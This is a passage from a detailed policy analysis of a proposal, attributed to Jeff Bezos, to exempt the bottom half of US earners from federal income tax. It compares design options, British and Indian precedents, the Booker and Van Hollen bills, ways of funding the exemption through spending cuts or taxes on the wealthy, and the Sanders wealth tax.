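This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody in the top half gets anything, that nobody changes their behavior to qualify, and that Congress cancels only what people owe after credits. If the exemption came before credits, many parents would get larger refunds. The Patriotic Millionaires, a group of wealthy people who campaign for higher taxes on the rich, give an example in *What Makes WATCA Unique?* A single parent of one child who earned $35,000 in 2025 owed $1,138 before credits. Her child tax credit canceled that, so she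 owed nothing and got a refund of $3,524. If her tax had been zero before credits, more of the child tax credit would have been paid to her in cash, and her refund would have been $4,162, which is $638 more.

Congress would also have to replace "the bottom half" with a dollar amount set in advance. Nobody knows a year's median income until the IRS has processed that year's returns, but a worker deciding in December whether to take an extra shift needs to know the limit then.

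### Four designs

The examples below use a single filer with no children who takes the standard deduction. The limit is $54,000, close to the 2023 median. Under 2026 law, she owes $4,300 at that income. The table shows how much she would save at different incomes under four versions of the exemption.

| Income | Strict cutoff | Phase-out to $75,000 | Zero rate for everyone | $54,000 standard deduction |
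|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,620 | $2,620 | $2,620 | $2,620 |
| $54,000 | $4,300 | $4,300 | $4,300 | $4,300 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $2,830 | $4,300 | $4,420 |
| $75,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,300 | $5,400 |
| $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,300 | $9,100 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $4,300 | $14,020 |

A strict cutoff is the most literal version of Bezos's proposal and the only one whose cost could come close to the $70 billion minimum. Anyone earning $54,000 or less would owe no federal income tax, and anyone earning more would owe the ordinary amount. A worker whose income rose from $54,000 to $54,001 would owe about $4,300 in income tax. Counting payroll tax, she would need a raise of about $5,350 to take home as much as she did at $54,000.

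People just above the income cutoff would try to get under it. A worker on $57,000 could put $3,000 into a pre-tax retirement plan, lowering her AGI to $54,000 and saving her $4,660 in income tax. She would come out ahead even if she lost the entire $3,000. Others would turn down overtime, ask for a bonus in January instead of December, or wait a year to sell shares. For every million single filers who got under the cutoff this way, the government would lose more than $4 billion a year.

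A phase-out removes the sudden jump in tax by withdrawing the benefit gradually. Suppose the tax rises evenly from zero at $54,000 to the ordinary $7,670 at $75,000. The worker then pays $7,670 on $21,000 of extra income, a marginal income tax rate of about 37 percent. Today her marginal rate in that range is 12 percent up to $66,500 and 22 percent above it. Payroll tax would raise the 37 percent to about 44 percent, and state and city income taxes in Queens would raise it above 50 percent. A warehouse supervisor on $60,000 would face about the same marginal federal income tax rate as someone earning $1 million a year, who pays 37 percent.

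A longer phase-out has a lower marginal rate but costs more. If it ended at $100,000 instead of $75,000, the rate would be about 29 percent, and many more people would get a partial tax cut. Somewhat under 20 million returns are likely to fall between $54,000 and $75,000, so even the shorter phase-out probably adds $25 billion to $30 billion a year to the minimum cost, bringing the total to around $100 billion.

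Congress could avoid both problems by charging everyone a zero rate on the first $54,000 and leaving the existing rates in place above that. No one would lose by earning more, and no one's marginal rate would rise. But single filers above that line, however rich, would also save $4,300 each. If each of the 76.5 million returns in the top half saved that amount, the cost would be about $330 billion a year on top of the $70 billion for the bottom half. This estimate is rough because couples would save only about $2,200 if their limit were also $54,000, and $8,600 if it were doubled. The total of $400 billion is nearly a fifth of all income tax revenue, and the top half would get over four-fifths of the savings.

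A larger standard deduction would give more to high earners than a zero rate would. A zero rate removes tax from the first dollars of taxable income, which are now taxed at 10 and 12 percent, while a deduction saves tax at the person's highest rate. Raising the standard deduction from $16,100 to $54,000 would save someone well into the 37 percent bracket about $14,000, which is 37 percent of the $37,900 increase. The saving could differ for people who already itemize, meaning that they deduct specific expenses such as mortgage interest instead of taking the standard deduction.

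The Patriotic Millionaires object to this design partly because it benefits high earners. They also point out that some states base their income taxes on federal taxable income, so a larger federal deduction would cut those states' revenue unless they changed their laws.

### Britain's personal allowance

Britain has exempted low earners by raising the personal allowance, the amount that nearly everyone can earn tax-free. The allowance was £6,475 in the tax year that began in April 2010. The coalition government that took office the next month promised to raise it to £10,000 and did so by 2014. Later governments raised it further, to £12,570 in 2021. By the mid-2010s, more than four in ten British adults paid no income tax.

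A worker on the 20 percent basic rate pays £1,219 less a year with the 2021 allowance than with the 2010 one. Prices rose by about a quarter in between, and the allowance would normally have risen with them, so the real gain was closer to £900. People earning less than the old allowance gained nothing because they already paid no income tax. Two-earner couples could gain twice, and many of them were in the upper half of household incomes.

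In Britain, a £100 income tax cut leaves a low-paid worker on universal credit, the main means-tested benefit, £45 better off, because the benefit falls by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay. American benefits work differently, but Congress would also have to decide whether they should count the extra take-home pay.

At first the British government took back most of the gain from higher earners by lowering the income at which the 40 percent rate started, from £43,875 in 2010 to £41,450 in 2013. Over those three years, a typical basic-rate taxpayer gained £593 and someone on £60,000 gained only £108, but more people paid the 40 percent rate. Congress could do something similar with a zero rate on the first $54,000. Starting the 22 percent bracket there, instead of at $66,500, would take back $1,250 of the $4,300 that the zero rate would save single people earning more than $66,500.

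Britain also withdraws £1 of the allowance for every £2 of income above £100,000. Someone with an income of £100,000 who earns another £100 pays £40 in tax on it and loses £50 of allowance, which adds another £20 of tax. The marginal income tax rate is therefore 60 percent until the allowance runs out at £125,140, and 45 percent above that. (Scotland sets its own rates, which are higher.) Many people in this range put money into their pensions to avoid the tax. The £100,000 threshold has not changed since 2010, so inflation has brought many more people into this range.

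The UK's tax-free personal allowance has been frozen at £12,570 since 2021, and the government plans to keep it there until 2031. Rising wages have already brought millions of people back into income tax. The limit on an American exemption would need to rise automatically, though a future Congress short of money could still suspend the increases.

### India's rebate

India's 2025 budget came much closer to a strict cutoff. Under the country's default tax system, a resident with ordinary income up to 1.2 million rupees, about $14,000 at the time, pays no income tax. The previous limit was 700,000 rupees. The usual tax rates still apply below the limit, but a rebate cancels the tax, which would be 60,000 rupees on an income of 1.2 million. Employees also get a standard deduction of 75,000 rupees, which effectively raises their limit to a salary of 1.275 million.

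Without a further rule, someone who earned one rupee over the limit would owe the whole 60,000. India prevents this with "marginal relief", which caps the tax at the amount by which income exceeds the limit. A person with 1.21 million rupees of taxable income would ordinarily owe 61,500 but pays only 10,000. The relief ends at about 1.27 million, where the ordinary tax no longer exceeds the cap.

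Marginal relief stops the tax from jumping, but people just over the limit still lose each extra rupee to tax. India adds a 4 percent levy to the tax bill, so they end up slightly worse off. With the same rule and a $54,000 limit, a single American earning $54,000 would keep none of a raise until her income reached about $58,900. She would also owe payroll tax on the raise, so a $4,000 raise would leave her about $300 poorer. That is far better than losing $4,300 by earning one dollar over the limit, as she would without marginal relief, but she would still have good reason to turn the raise down.

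India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said the changes would cost about 1 trillion rupees a year in lost income tax. That included lower rates for people above the limit, which saved 110,000 rupees for someone earning 2.4 million. The rebate is evidence that a large country can run this kind of cutoff, but it is a poor guide to the cost of exempting half of American earners, because most Indians already earn too little to owe income tax and 1.2 million rupees is about six times the country's average income per person.

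### Booker's Keep Your Pay Act

Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, chose the larger standard deduction in the *Keep Your Pay Act* (U.S. Congress 2026), S. 4042, which he introduced on March 10, 2026, ten weeks before Bezos's interview. The bill would raise the deduction to $75,000 for married couples filing jointly, $56,250 for heads of household and $37,500 for single people. It would also increase the child tax credit to $4,320 a year for children under six and $3,600 for older children, pay it in full to parents who owe no tax, and expand the earned income tax credit for workers without children.

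The widely quoted $75,000 therefore applies only to couples. A single nurse on that salary would still owe about $4,250, which is $3,420 less than now. The larger deduction would also end after 2035, according to CongressDocket's summary of the bill, formally titled *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*.

Senator Cory Booker's office says the plan "would be fully paid for" by closing loopholes, raising the corporate tax rate, taxing stock buybacks more heavily and other measures. The CongressDocket summary lists none of these and describes only one tax increase, a rise in the top two income tax rates from 35 and 37 percent to 41 and 43 percent, also until the end of 2035.

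That increase would cover only a small part of the cost. *The Keep Your Pay Act* (Novak 2026), an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that the tax cuts would cost $6.4 trillion over ten years and that the higher top rates would raise $1.4 trillion. *Details and Analysis of the Van Hollen and Booker Tax Cut Plans*, by Watson and York for the Tax Foundation, puts the tax cuts at $7.8 trillion and the new revenue at $1.1 trillion. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that builds tax simulation software, found a net ten-year cost of $5.2 trillion, according to a post collected by Capitol Releases. The three estimates of the net cost of the bill as introduced therefore range from $5 trillion to $6.7 trillion.

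The bill's credits would help poor families a great deal, but its deduction would do little for them. Novak estimates that the whole package would raise the lowest fifth's after-tax income by an average of $1,840, or 21 percent, almost entirely through the credits. Households between the 80th and 90th percentiles would gain the most in dollars, at $7,755. Using Booker's calculator, CBS News found that a childless couple earning $300,000 would save about $10,000 a year.

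*Deductions vs. Rate Caps* (Novak 2026) looks at the deduction on its own and estimates that the lowest fifth of households would gain nothing and the next fifth would gain $445 on average. The averages imply that roughly four-fifths of the money would go to the top two-fifths. The share of filers who itemize would fall from 13.3 to 2.3 percent, so about 18.5 million would lose the deduction for mortgage interest and much of the tax incentive to give to charity. Their tax returns would be simpler, but charities and the housing industry would presumably fight the change.

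### Van Hollen's Working Americans' Tax Cut Act

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, introduced his bill, S. 4083, two days after Booker's. It leaves the standard deduction unchanged and adds a second way to calculate income tax, which its sponsors call an alternative maximum tax. Eligible people would calculate their tax both ways and pay the smaller amount.

The *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act* (U.S. Congress 2026) sets an alternative tax of 25.5 percent on income above an exemption of $46,000 for single people, $64,400 for heads of household and $92,000 for couples. Anyone with income below the exemption owes nothing. People are eligible only if their income is less than 175 percent of their exemption, which is $80,500 for a single person and $161,000 for a couple. The limits rise with inflation.

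The $46,000 comes from an estimate of what a single adult needs to cover basic living costs, according to *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act*, from the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen wants to exempt the income people need to live on, whereas Bezos wanted to exempt people because they pay a small share of the total tax. The IRS ranking makes retirees with large Social Security benefits look poorer than they are. The bill would avoid this by counting all Social Security benefits as income when it applies these limits.

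A single worker on $50,000 would owe 25.5 percent of $4,000, or $1,020, instead of $3,820. The saving is largest at $46,000, where it is about $3,340, and shrinks as income rises. The bill therefore phases out its tax cut, using a marginal rate of 25.5 percent in a range where single people now pay 12 and then 22 percent.

The "cliff" that Novak criticizes at the eligibility limit, where people abruptly return to the ordinary tax, is real but tiny. A single wage earner just under $80,500 saves only about $80, which she would lose by crossing the limit. The sponsors seem to have chosen the rate and the limit so that the benefit has almost disappeared by then. Someone crossing the limit in the strict version of Bezos's exemption would lose more than fifty times as much.

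The bill also avoids the marriage penalty that an exemption based on returns could create. The nurse and the Amazon worker from Bezos's interview would owe a combined $8,925 whether they were single or married to each other, because the exemption for a couple is twice the exemption for one person.

The table compares the two bills with current law. It shows single filers without children, except where it says otherwise, and leaves out credits.

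| | Current law, 2026 | Booker | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person owes nothing up to | $16,100 | $37,500 | $46,000 |
| Head of household owes nothing up to | $24,150 | $56,250 | $64,400 |
| Married couple owes nothing up to | $32,200 | $75,000 | $92,000 |
| Tax on $52,000 (Amazon worker) | $4,060 | $1,490 | $1,530 |
| Tax on $75,000 (nurse) | $7,670 | $4,250 | $7,400 |
| Tax on $200,000 | $36,730 | $31,600 | $36,730 |

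Van Hollen's bill would save the nurse in Bezos's example $275 a year and the Amazon worker about $2,530.

To pay for the tax cut, the bill adds a surtax on incomes above $1 million for single people and $1.5 million for couples. The rate starts at 5 percent and rises to 10 and then 12 percent on higher slices of income. Estimates differ on whether the surtax would raise slightly more or slightly less than the tax cut would cost. The next table compares these estimates with those for Booker's bill from 2026 to 2035.

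| | Novak | Watson and York |
|---|---|---|
| Booker: cost of tax cuts | $6.4 trillion | $7.8 trillion |
| Booker: revenue from higher top rates | $1.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Booker: effect on federal revenue | −$5.0 trillion | −$6.7 trillion |
| Van Hollen: cost of tax cut | $1.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Van Hollen: revenue from surtax | $1.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Van Hollen: effect on federal revenue | +$264 billion | −$86 billion |

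Watson and York's figure for Van Hollen's bill is probably the better guide. *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act* (Novak 2026) assumes that the surtax thresholds stay fixed, so inflation brings more people over them each year. But the bill raises the thresholds with inflation, so Novak's revenue estimate is likely too high. Van Hollen's office cites a Yale Budget Lab estimate of $1.46 trillion, which is very close to Watson and York's.

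Van Hollen's tax cut has the higher exemption but would cost much less. Novak estimates that in 2027, the first full year, Booker's deduction would cost $431 billion and Van Hollen's alternative tax $125 billion. He stresses that deductions are worth more to people in higher tax brackets, but the income limit probably explains more of the difference. A zero rate on the first $54,000 would give a single millionaire no more than a single nurse, but it would still cost about $400 billion a year because everyone would get it.

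Van Hollen's bill gives nothing to most of the poorest households because they already owe no income tax. Watson and York estimate that 38 percent of filers would get a tax cut in 2027, compared with 82 percent under Booker's bill. Novak estimates that households in the second-lowest fifth would save an average of $465, and those in the next two fifths about $1,500.

The sponsors want to combine the bill with larger refundable credits to help the poorest households as well. Van Hollen also cosponsors separate bills to expand the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit (Wamhoff 2026, *Analysis of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's Approach to Tax Policy*). The surtax raises only about enough to pay for the alternative tax, so the larger credits would need another source of funding.

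Watson and York expect both plans to shrink the economy slightly in the long run, by 0.1 percent under Van Hollen's and 0.3 percent under Booker's. The cuts for lower and middle earners would encourage work by lowering many people's marginal rates, but in their model the higher taxes at the top and the larger deficits more than offset this.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law, and neither appears to have had a committee vote by early December 2026. Both went to the Senate Finance Committee in March, and in August ustax.tools' *2026 Tax Proposals Tracker* (2026) still listed no scheduled vote for either. Accounting Today's *Democrats introduce bill to eliminate or reduce income taxes* gave Van Hollen's bill little chance from the start because Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. If this Congress doesn't pass the bills before it ends on January 3, 2027,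 they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Van Hollen's bill has much more support than Booker's. Eighteen other senators, including Booker, signed on when he introduced it, and there is a companion bill in the House. In April, the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 listed Booker as the only sponsor of his own bill.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill modeled on Bezos's proposal. The August tracker lists none, and the two Democratic bills predate his interview. Van Hollen's bill, the closest to Bezos's proposal, would exempt nearly all couples and single parents in the bottom half, and single people earning up to $46,000. A single worker earning $54,000 would still owe $2,040, less than half her current tax.

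## Who should cover the cost?

Bezos wants the federal government to pay for the exemption by cutting waste, and he told Sorkin that taxing him more would not help a teacher or a nurse in Queens. The exemption would cost at least about $70 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of federal spending, so Congress could find the savings if it wanted to. But the government's last big search for waste had no visible effect on spending, and a fairly small tax increase on the rich would raise the same amount.

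### Finding 3 percent

The federal government spent $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and collected $5.4 trillion, leaving a deficit of $1.99 trillion, according to *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026). Three percent of that spending is $222 billion, about three times the exemption's minimum cost. Bezos mixed up the two 3 percent figures and made the job sound harder than it is, because his Amazon finance chief would only need to find 1 percent of spending.

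But the finance chief would start with a budget that is already short by more than a quarter, and savings that pay for a tax cut can't also reduce the deficit. If Congress passed the exemption without paying for it, the government would borrow another $70 billion every year. Ten-year Treasury bonds now yield over 5 percent. At 5 percent, the debt would be about $880 billion higher after a decade, and interest on it would be $44 billion a year.

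Bezos said the country has a spending problem, not a revenue problem. Historical averages give his claim some support, because spending is further from its average than revenue is. Spending is now about 23 percent of GDP, compared with an average of about 21 percent over the past 50 years. Revenue is between 16 and 17 percent, compared with an average of about 17. However, much of the extra spending is interest and benefits for an aging population, which better management would do little to reduce.

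Social Security and Medicare are the two largest items in the budget. Interest is third, ahead of defense and Medicaid. It rose by nearly $80 billion in a single year, more than the exemption's minimum cost. Pay, where a company might look first for savings, is only about 8 percent of federal spending. The Cato Institute estimates that cutting the federal workforce by a tenth would save about $40 billion a year.

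Reason points to a more promising target, the $186 billion in "improper payments" that government auditors estimated agencies made in fiscal 2025. That is more than twice what the exemption would cost at a minimum. Not all of it is waste, because the term also covers underpayments and payments with missing paperwork. The total includes $21 billion in earned income tax credit payments. If Congress stopped those payments to fund the exemption, it would take money from some low-paid workers to give to others.

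### What DOGE saved

The closest test of Bezos's claim is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. President Trump set it up in January 2025 to cut federal waste, and Musk led it at first. Its savings target started at $2 trillion, then fell to $1 trillion and later to $150 billion, according to the Cato Institute. By its own count, DOGE saved $215 billion, almost exactly 3 percent of the federal budget.

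DOGE attributed $110 billion of that total to canceled contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, examined those claims in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) and found that $27.4 billion of the claimed savings came from contracts that agencies had never terminated. For 96 percent of the grant savings, DOGE published too little information for anyone to check its method. The lease savings, listed as $113 million, added up to $53.5 million.

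In one entry, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at military clinics and hospitals. It had agreed to leave that contract alone after officials explained what it was for, but it kept listing the savings. In another case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract, extended it by six months, and then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work.

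GAO examined 21 contracts and found that agencies had released $77.8 million. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion from two of them alone. The sample was too small to represent the whole list, and GAO acknowledged that some agencies might spend less later because they had lowered the maximum value of a contract. But POLITICO had earlier found a similar gap, with about $1.4 billion in real savings among $32.7 billion of contract claims, according to an extract published by Claremont McKenna College. POLITICO added that none of the savings would reduce the deficit unless Congress acted, because the money had gone back to agencies that are legally required to spend it.

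The Cato Institute, which supported DOGE's aims, reached much the same conclusion from the overall budget. Federal employment fell by 271,000, or 9 percent, in less than ten months, but the government still spent about $248 billion more, after inflation, in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Cato says this is because most federal spending goes to benefits that only Congress can cut.

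The table compares these sums with federal spending in fiscal 2026. DOGE's figure includes savings spread over several years, while the exemption would cost money every year.

| | Amount | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for the bottom half, minimum yearly cost | $70 billion | 0.9% |
| A 10 percent cut in the federal workforce | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Improper payments, fiscal 2025 | $186 billion | 2.5% |
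| DOGE's claimed savings, total | $215 billion | 2.9% |
| Net interest | $1,050 billion | 14% |
| Deficit | $1,990 billion | 27% |

Congress may still be able to reach 1 percent where DOGE failed, because it can do things that DOGE could not. The 2025 tax law cut Medicaid and health insurance subsidies by $1.1 trillion, according to Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna's summary of their bill, *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (2026). Spread over ten years, that is $110 billion a year, enough to pay for the cheapest version of the exemption. But those cuts took health coverage from people on low incomes, so paying for the exemption in the same way would leave some of the people it was meant to help worse off.

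### New York's schools

Bezos's main example of waste was New York City's school system. He told CNBC that the city spends $44,000 per student, 30 percent more than Chicago, Los Angeles and Boston and three times as much as Miami and Houston. He also said only 28 percent of its eighth graders are at their reading level.

The figure of $44,000 per student is about right if it includes all costs. New York City spends roughly $40 billion a year on schools with around 900,000 students, though the exact figure depends on how it counts pensions, debt and payments to charter schools. The comparison with other cities is harder to trust, because Bezos did not say whether their figures include the same costs. New York also has to pay more than Houston or Miami for staff and buildings. These factors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference, so his suspicion that the city spends inefficiently is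 reasonable.

His reading figure is more misleading because it appears to be the share of students who reach the "proficient" level on the national reading test, a higher standard than reading at grade level. About 30 percent of eighth graders nationally reached it in 2024, so New York's result is close to average. That still supports his point that the extra money has not produced better results.

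The bigger problem is that the example has little to do with the federal budget. The city and the state pay for nearly all of the school system, and the federal government pays for well under a tenth, so hardly any savings would reach the Treasury. Bezos also wanted more of the school money to go to teachers, which would use up part of the savings.

### Could taxing Bezos help the nurse?

Bezos said that people can't logically connect doubling his taxes with helping a teacher in Queens.

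Higher taxes on the rich can pay for tax cuts for lower earners, because Congress can do both in the same law. Bezos says he pays billions of dollars in taxes but has not said how much a year. If he pays $2 billion a year, doubling it would cover the federal income tax of about 260,000 nurses earning $75,000 each. Split across the bottom half of earners, the extra $2 billion would come to $26 per tax return. Bezos is right that his own taxes could not pay for his proposal, but nobody has suggested that he should pay for it alone.

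The top 1 percent paid about $820 billion in federal income tax in 2023. Raising another $70 billion from them would lift their average rate from 26.3 percent to about 28.5 percent, if they didn't respond by reporting less income. Van Hollen's bill pays for its tax cut this way, through its surtax.

Bezos also named some sources of revenue. He complained about "crony capitalism" and said the tax code has too many loopholes for particular industries, including real estate and Hollywood films. Closing a loophole raises someone's taxes, so his complaint fits poorly with his claim that the country does not have a revenue problem.

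Bezos made a better argument when he said that tax money often ends up "dissolving" in bureaucracy. Reason likewise argues that more revenue "doesn't mean wiser spending". If Congress raised Bezos's taxes and put the money into a badly run program, the nurse might see no benefit. The school example illustrates this fairly, despite its problems. But this is an argument against spending the money on programs, and Bezos is proposing a tax cut, which would reach the nurse directly through her paycheck. A later Congress could repeal the exemption and keep the tax increase, but it could also repeal the exemption if spending cuts had paid for it.

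In his reply on behalf of the Queens teachers, Mamdani did not explain how the money would reach them. He was then campaigning with New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for a tax on second homes in the city worth $5 million or more. International Business Times UK's *Taxing the Rich Won't Help* (2026) reports that Mamdani expected the tax to raise $500 million a year, while the city's comptroller estimated about $340 million. Neither man proposed giving all of it to teachers, but that would give each of the city's roughly 75,000 public school teachers between $4,500 and $6,700 a year.

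Bezos, who owns property in the city, agreed with Mamdani on this tax, the only specific one that came up between them, and called it "a fine thing for New York to do". But he objected to a video in which Mamdani promoted it outside the building where the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin owns a $238 million penthouse.

### How much tax Bezos pays

A higher income tax rate might not raise Bezos's taxes by much, because most of his gains never count as income. The best evidence comes from *The Secret IRS Files*, a 2021 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, which obtained years of tax records for thousands of the richest Americans.

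From 2014 to 2018, Bezos's wealth grew by $99 billion, according to Forbes estimates. He reported $4.22 billion of income and paid $973 million in federal tax. ProPublica divided the tax by the growth in his wealth and called the result, 0.98 percent, his "true tax rate". Robert Reich used that figure against him in May. As a share of his reported income, the tax was 23 percent.

The two rates differ because US law taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells them. Bezos's salary from Amazon was about $80,000 a year, close to the nurse's, and most of the growth in his wealth came from Amazon shares he kept.

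Critics of tax rates based on wealth growth object that an income tax is supposed to tax income. The investor Carl Icahn, who had paid no federal income tax in some years, told ProPublica, "There's a reason it's called income tax." Paper gains can also disappear, as they did when Amazon's share price fell by about half in 2022, and a rate based on wealth growth makes no sense in a year when wealth shrinks.

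ProPublica's measure also gives strange results for ordinary people. ProPublica found that typical wage earners in their early 40s gained about $65,000 in wealth over the five years and paid almost $62,000 in tax. That makes their "true tax rate" about 95 percent, mainly because they spend most of what they earn. Economists usually prefer a broader definition of income, which is spending plus the change in wealth. On that definition, the ordinary household's rate is much lower, but Bezos's would have fallen only from 0.98 percent to about 0.94 percent even if he had spent $1 billion a year. The 0.98 percent figure is therefore a reasonable description of Bezos's rate, but a poor basis for comparing him with a nurse.

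Sanders and Khanna's claim that billionaires pay a lower tax rate than the average nurse is clearly right only if Bezos's unsold gains count as income. His tax rate on reported income was 23 percent, while the nurse in Queens pays 10 percent in federal income tax, or 18 percent with her payroll tax included. If her employer's payroll tax also counts as part of both her pay and her taxes, her rate is nearly 24 percent, slightly higher than his.

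Bezos himself paid no federal income tax in 2007, when Amazon's shares more than doubled, because losses and deductions offset his $46 million of income. In 2011 he reported a loss and received a $4,000 tax credit for his children. The IRS ranks taxpayers by reported income, so it would probably have placed him near the very bottom that year, and an exemption for the bottom half would have covered one of the richest people in the world.

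### Borrowing against shares

Shareholders who need cash can borrow instead of selling their shares, since a loan is not income. Edward McCaffery, a tax law professor, called this strategy "buy, borrow, die". When Sorkin raised it, Bezos said that as far as he knew there was "no truth" to it.

Suppose a founder owns shares that cost her almost nothing and wants $10 million to spend. At a 20 percent capital gains rate, she has to sell $12.5 million of shares and pay $2.5 million in tax. Or she can keep the shares and borrow $10 million against them.

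If the shares grow by 5 percent a year and the lender adds 5 percent annual interest to the loan, then after ten years she has $20.4 million of shares and a debt of $16.3 million. If she then sells the shares, she owes $4.1 million in tax, which takes everything left after repaying the loan. Merely delaying the tax has left her no better off than if she had sold at the start.

The strategy pays off if the shares grow faster than the loan, as Amazon's have for most of its history. It also pays off if the founder dies before selling. The law then treats her heirs as if they had bought the shares at their price when she died, so nobody ever pays income tax on the earlier gain. They can sell the shares, repay the loan and keep the $4.1 million. The 40 percent estate tax could still take part of it, but ProPublica describes how rich families use trusts and foundations to avoid much of that tax.

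Some billionaires do borrow against their shares. ProPublica found that Larry Ellison of Oracle had a credit line secured by about $10 billion of shares, and that Musk had pledged Tesla shares worth $57.7 billion as collateral for personal loans. It gave no evidence that Bezos does the same. Bezos told CNBC that he regularly sells Amazon stock to fund Blue Origin and other companies, and pays tax each time. That is a fair defense of his own conduct, but it doesn't show that the strategy is a myth. He also said that if the loophole was real, Congress should close it.

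### Sanders's wealth tax

A bill from Sanders and Khanna would charge the country's 938 billionaires 5 percent of their net worth every year. It names Bezos but is not a reply to his proposal, since they announced it in March 2026, more than two months before the interview. They calculated that he would owe about $11 billion, but on the $279 billion fortune that CBS News reported in May, he would owe $14 billion, or a fifth of the exemption's minimum cost.

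They say the tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years and pay for the following:

| Use of the money | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reversing the cuts to Medicaid and health insurance subsidies | $1,100 billion |
| $3,000 for each person in households with incomes up to $150,000 | $959 billion |
| Building and repairing affordable homes | $856 billion |
| Limiting child care costs to 7 percent of a family's income | $700 billion |
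| Home health care through Medicaid | $300 billion |
| Dental, vision and hearing care through Medicare | $290 billion |
| A minimum salary of $60,000 for public school teachers | $152 billion |

A single nurse earning $75,000 would get $3,000 once, compared with $7,670 a year if Congress abolished her federal income tax. The teacher in Queens could also get the $3,000, but the minimum salary would not raise that teacher's pay, because New York City already pays new teachers more than $60,000.

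These items add up to almost exactly $4.4 trillion, so the plan can't fund them all if the tax raises less than expected. It would also run short in the first year. *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the first year's revenue would fund the $3,000 payments, but the payments cost $959 billion, and the economists who estimated the revenue expect the tax to raise only about $369 billion a year at first. Sanders would have to borrow the rest or delay some payments.

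Those economists, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2026), started with Forbes's figure of $8.2 trillion for total billionaire wealth, applied the 5 percent rate, and subtracted a tenth for evasion and avoidance. They argue that the IRS could audit taxpayers very thoroughly because fewer than a thousand would owe the tax. American citizens who moved abroad would still owe it, and the bill would take 60 percent of the taxable wealth of anyone who gave up their citizenship.

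Watson and Durante, in *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders' Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, think billionaires would avoid much more than a tenth of the tax. They point out that if an investment earns 5 percent a year, a 5 percent wealth tax takes the entire return. They estimate that a third of the tax would go unpaid, using an assumption that Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2020 presidential campaign adopted for its own wealth tax. That would cut the revenue to $3.3 trillion. The tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau expects about $2.3 trillion, a little over half of what Sanders plans to spend.

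The bill also has a cliff, like the strict version of Bezos's exemption. Watson and Durante say the tax would apply to a person's whole fortune once it reached $1 billion. Crossing that threshold would raise the person's bill from nothing to $50 million.

European experience suggests caution about wealth taxes. The economist Kent Smetters told Fortune (2026) that almost all repealed wealth taxes raised 0.3 percent of GDP or less. Switzerland's raises about 1.2 percent, the share Saez and Zucman predict for Sanders's tax, but it applies to a large part of the population at low rates. Sanders's tax would have to raise that share from fewer than a thousand people. European governments also struggled with people moving their money or themselves across borders, but Sanders's bill would make such moves much harder.

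Some assets would be harder to value than others. Anyone can look up the price of Bezos's Amazon shares, but Blue Origin has never sold shares to the public. The IRS would have to estimate its value every year, and Bezos would have good reason to argue for a low estimate.

Musk raised a different objection in 2023, when he wrote that taxing every billionaire at 100 percent "barely makes a dent in the national debt". Gioino confirms the arithmetic, since $8.2 trillion is about a fifth of the $40 trillion debt. But the exemption would cost far less than that, at $70 billion a year. A 1 percent tax on the same billionaires' wealth would raise around $75 billion a year under either Saez and Zucman's assumption about avoidance or Watson and Durante's. Bezos would owe about $2.8 billion, which may be close to the doubling of his taxes that he said would help nobody. Together, the billionaires'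 payments would cover the income tax of everyone in the bottom half, including the Amazon worker's $4,060.

The tax could also apply to people who are not billionaires. The Tax Policy Center's *Taxing Wealth in the United States* (2025) estimates that a 1 percent tax on wealth above $50 million, or $25 million for unmarried people, would raise nearly $2 trillion over ten years.

Lowering the rate would not solve the constitutional problem. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, so a state with no billionaires would pay as much as an equally populous state with 50 of them. The Sixteenth Amendment lifts this rule for taxes on income. Lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax is a direct tax, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on one like Sanders's. In 2024, in *Moore v. United States*, the Court declined to decide whether Congress can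 tax even the gains on someone's assets before they sell them.

Taxing gains when the owner dies would probably be safer, and it would close the loophole that makes "buy, borrow, die" worthwhile. The government would have to value a fortune only once, which it already does for the estate tax. But the money would arrive slowly, since owners like Bezos, who is 62, may live for decades, while the exemption would cost $70 billion a year from the start.

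## Should everyone pay some income tax?

An exemption for the bottom half would raise the share of American households that owe no federal income tax from about 40 percent to about 60 percent. Bezos thinks that would be an improvement. Critics on the right expect people who pay no income tax to vote for too much government, while critics on the left expect them to stop defending government. Neither side has much evidence from the United States, but Bezos's reasons for preferring zero to a very low tax are also weak.

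### Zero or nearly zero

Bezos mainly wants to give struggling people some relief, and cutting their income tax to a small amount would do that almost as well as eliminating it. If Congress cut the Amazon worker's $4,060 income tax by 90 percent, the worker would gain about $305 a month. Cutting it to zero would add only another $34 a month.

The best argument for cutting the tax all the way to zero is paperwork, because someone who owes $50 fills in much the same forms as someone who owes $5,000. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *2026 Tax Complexity* (2026) cites an IRS estimate that the average taxpayer spends about 12 hours and $290 on a return. Simple returns take less, but it is still hard to justify requiring someone to file one just to collect $50.

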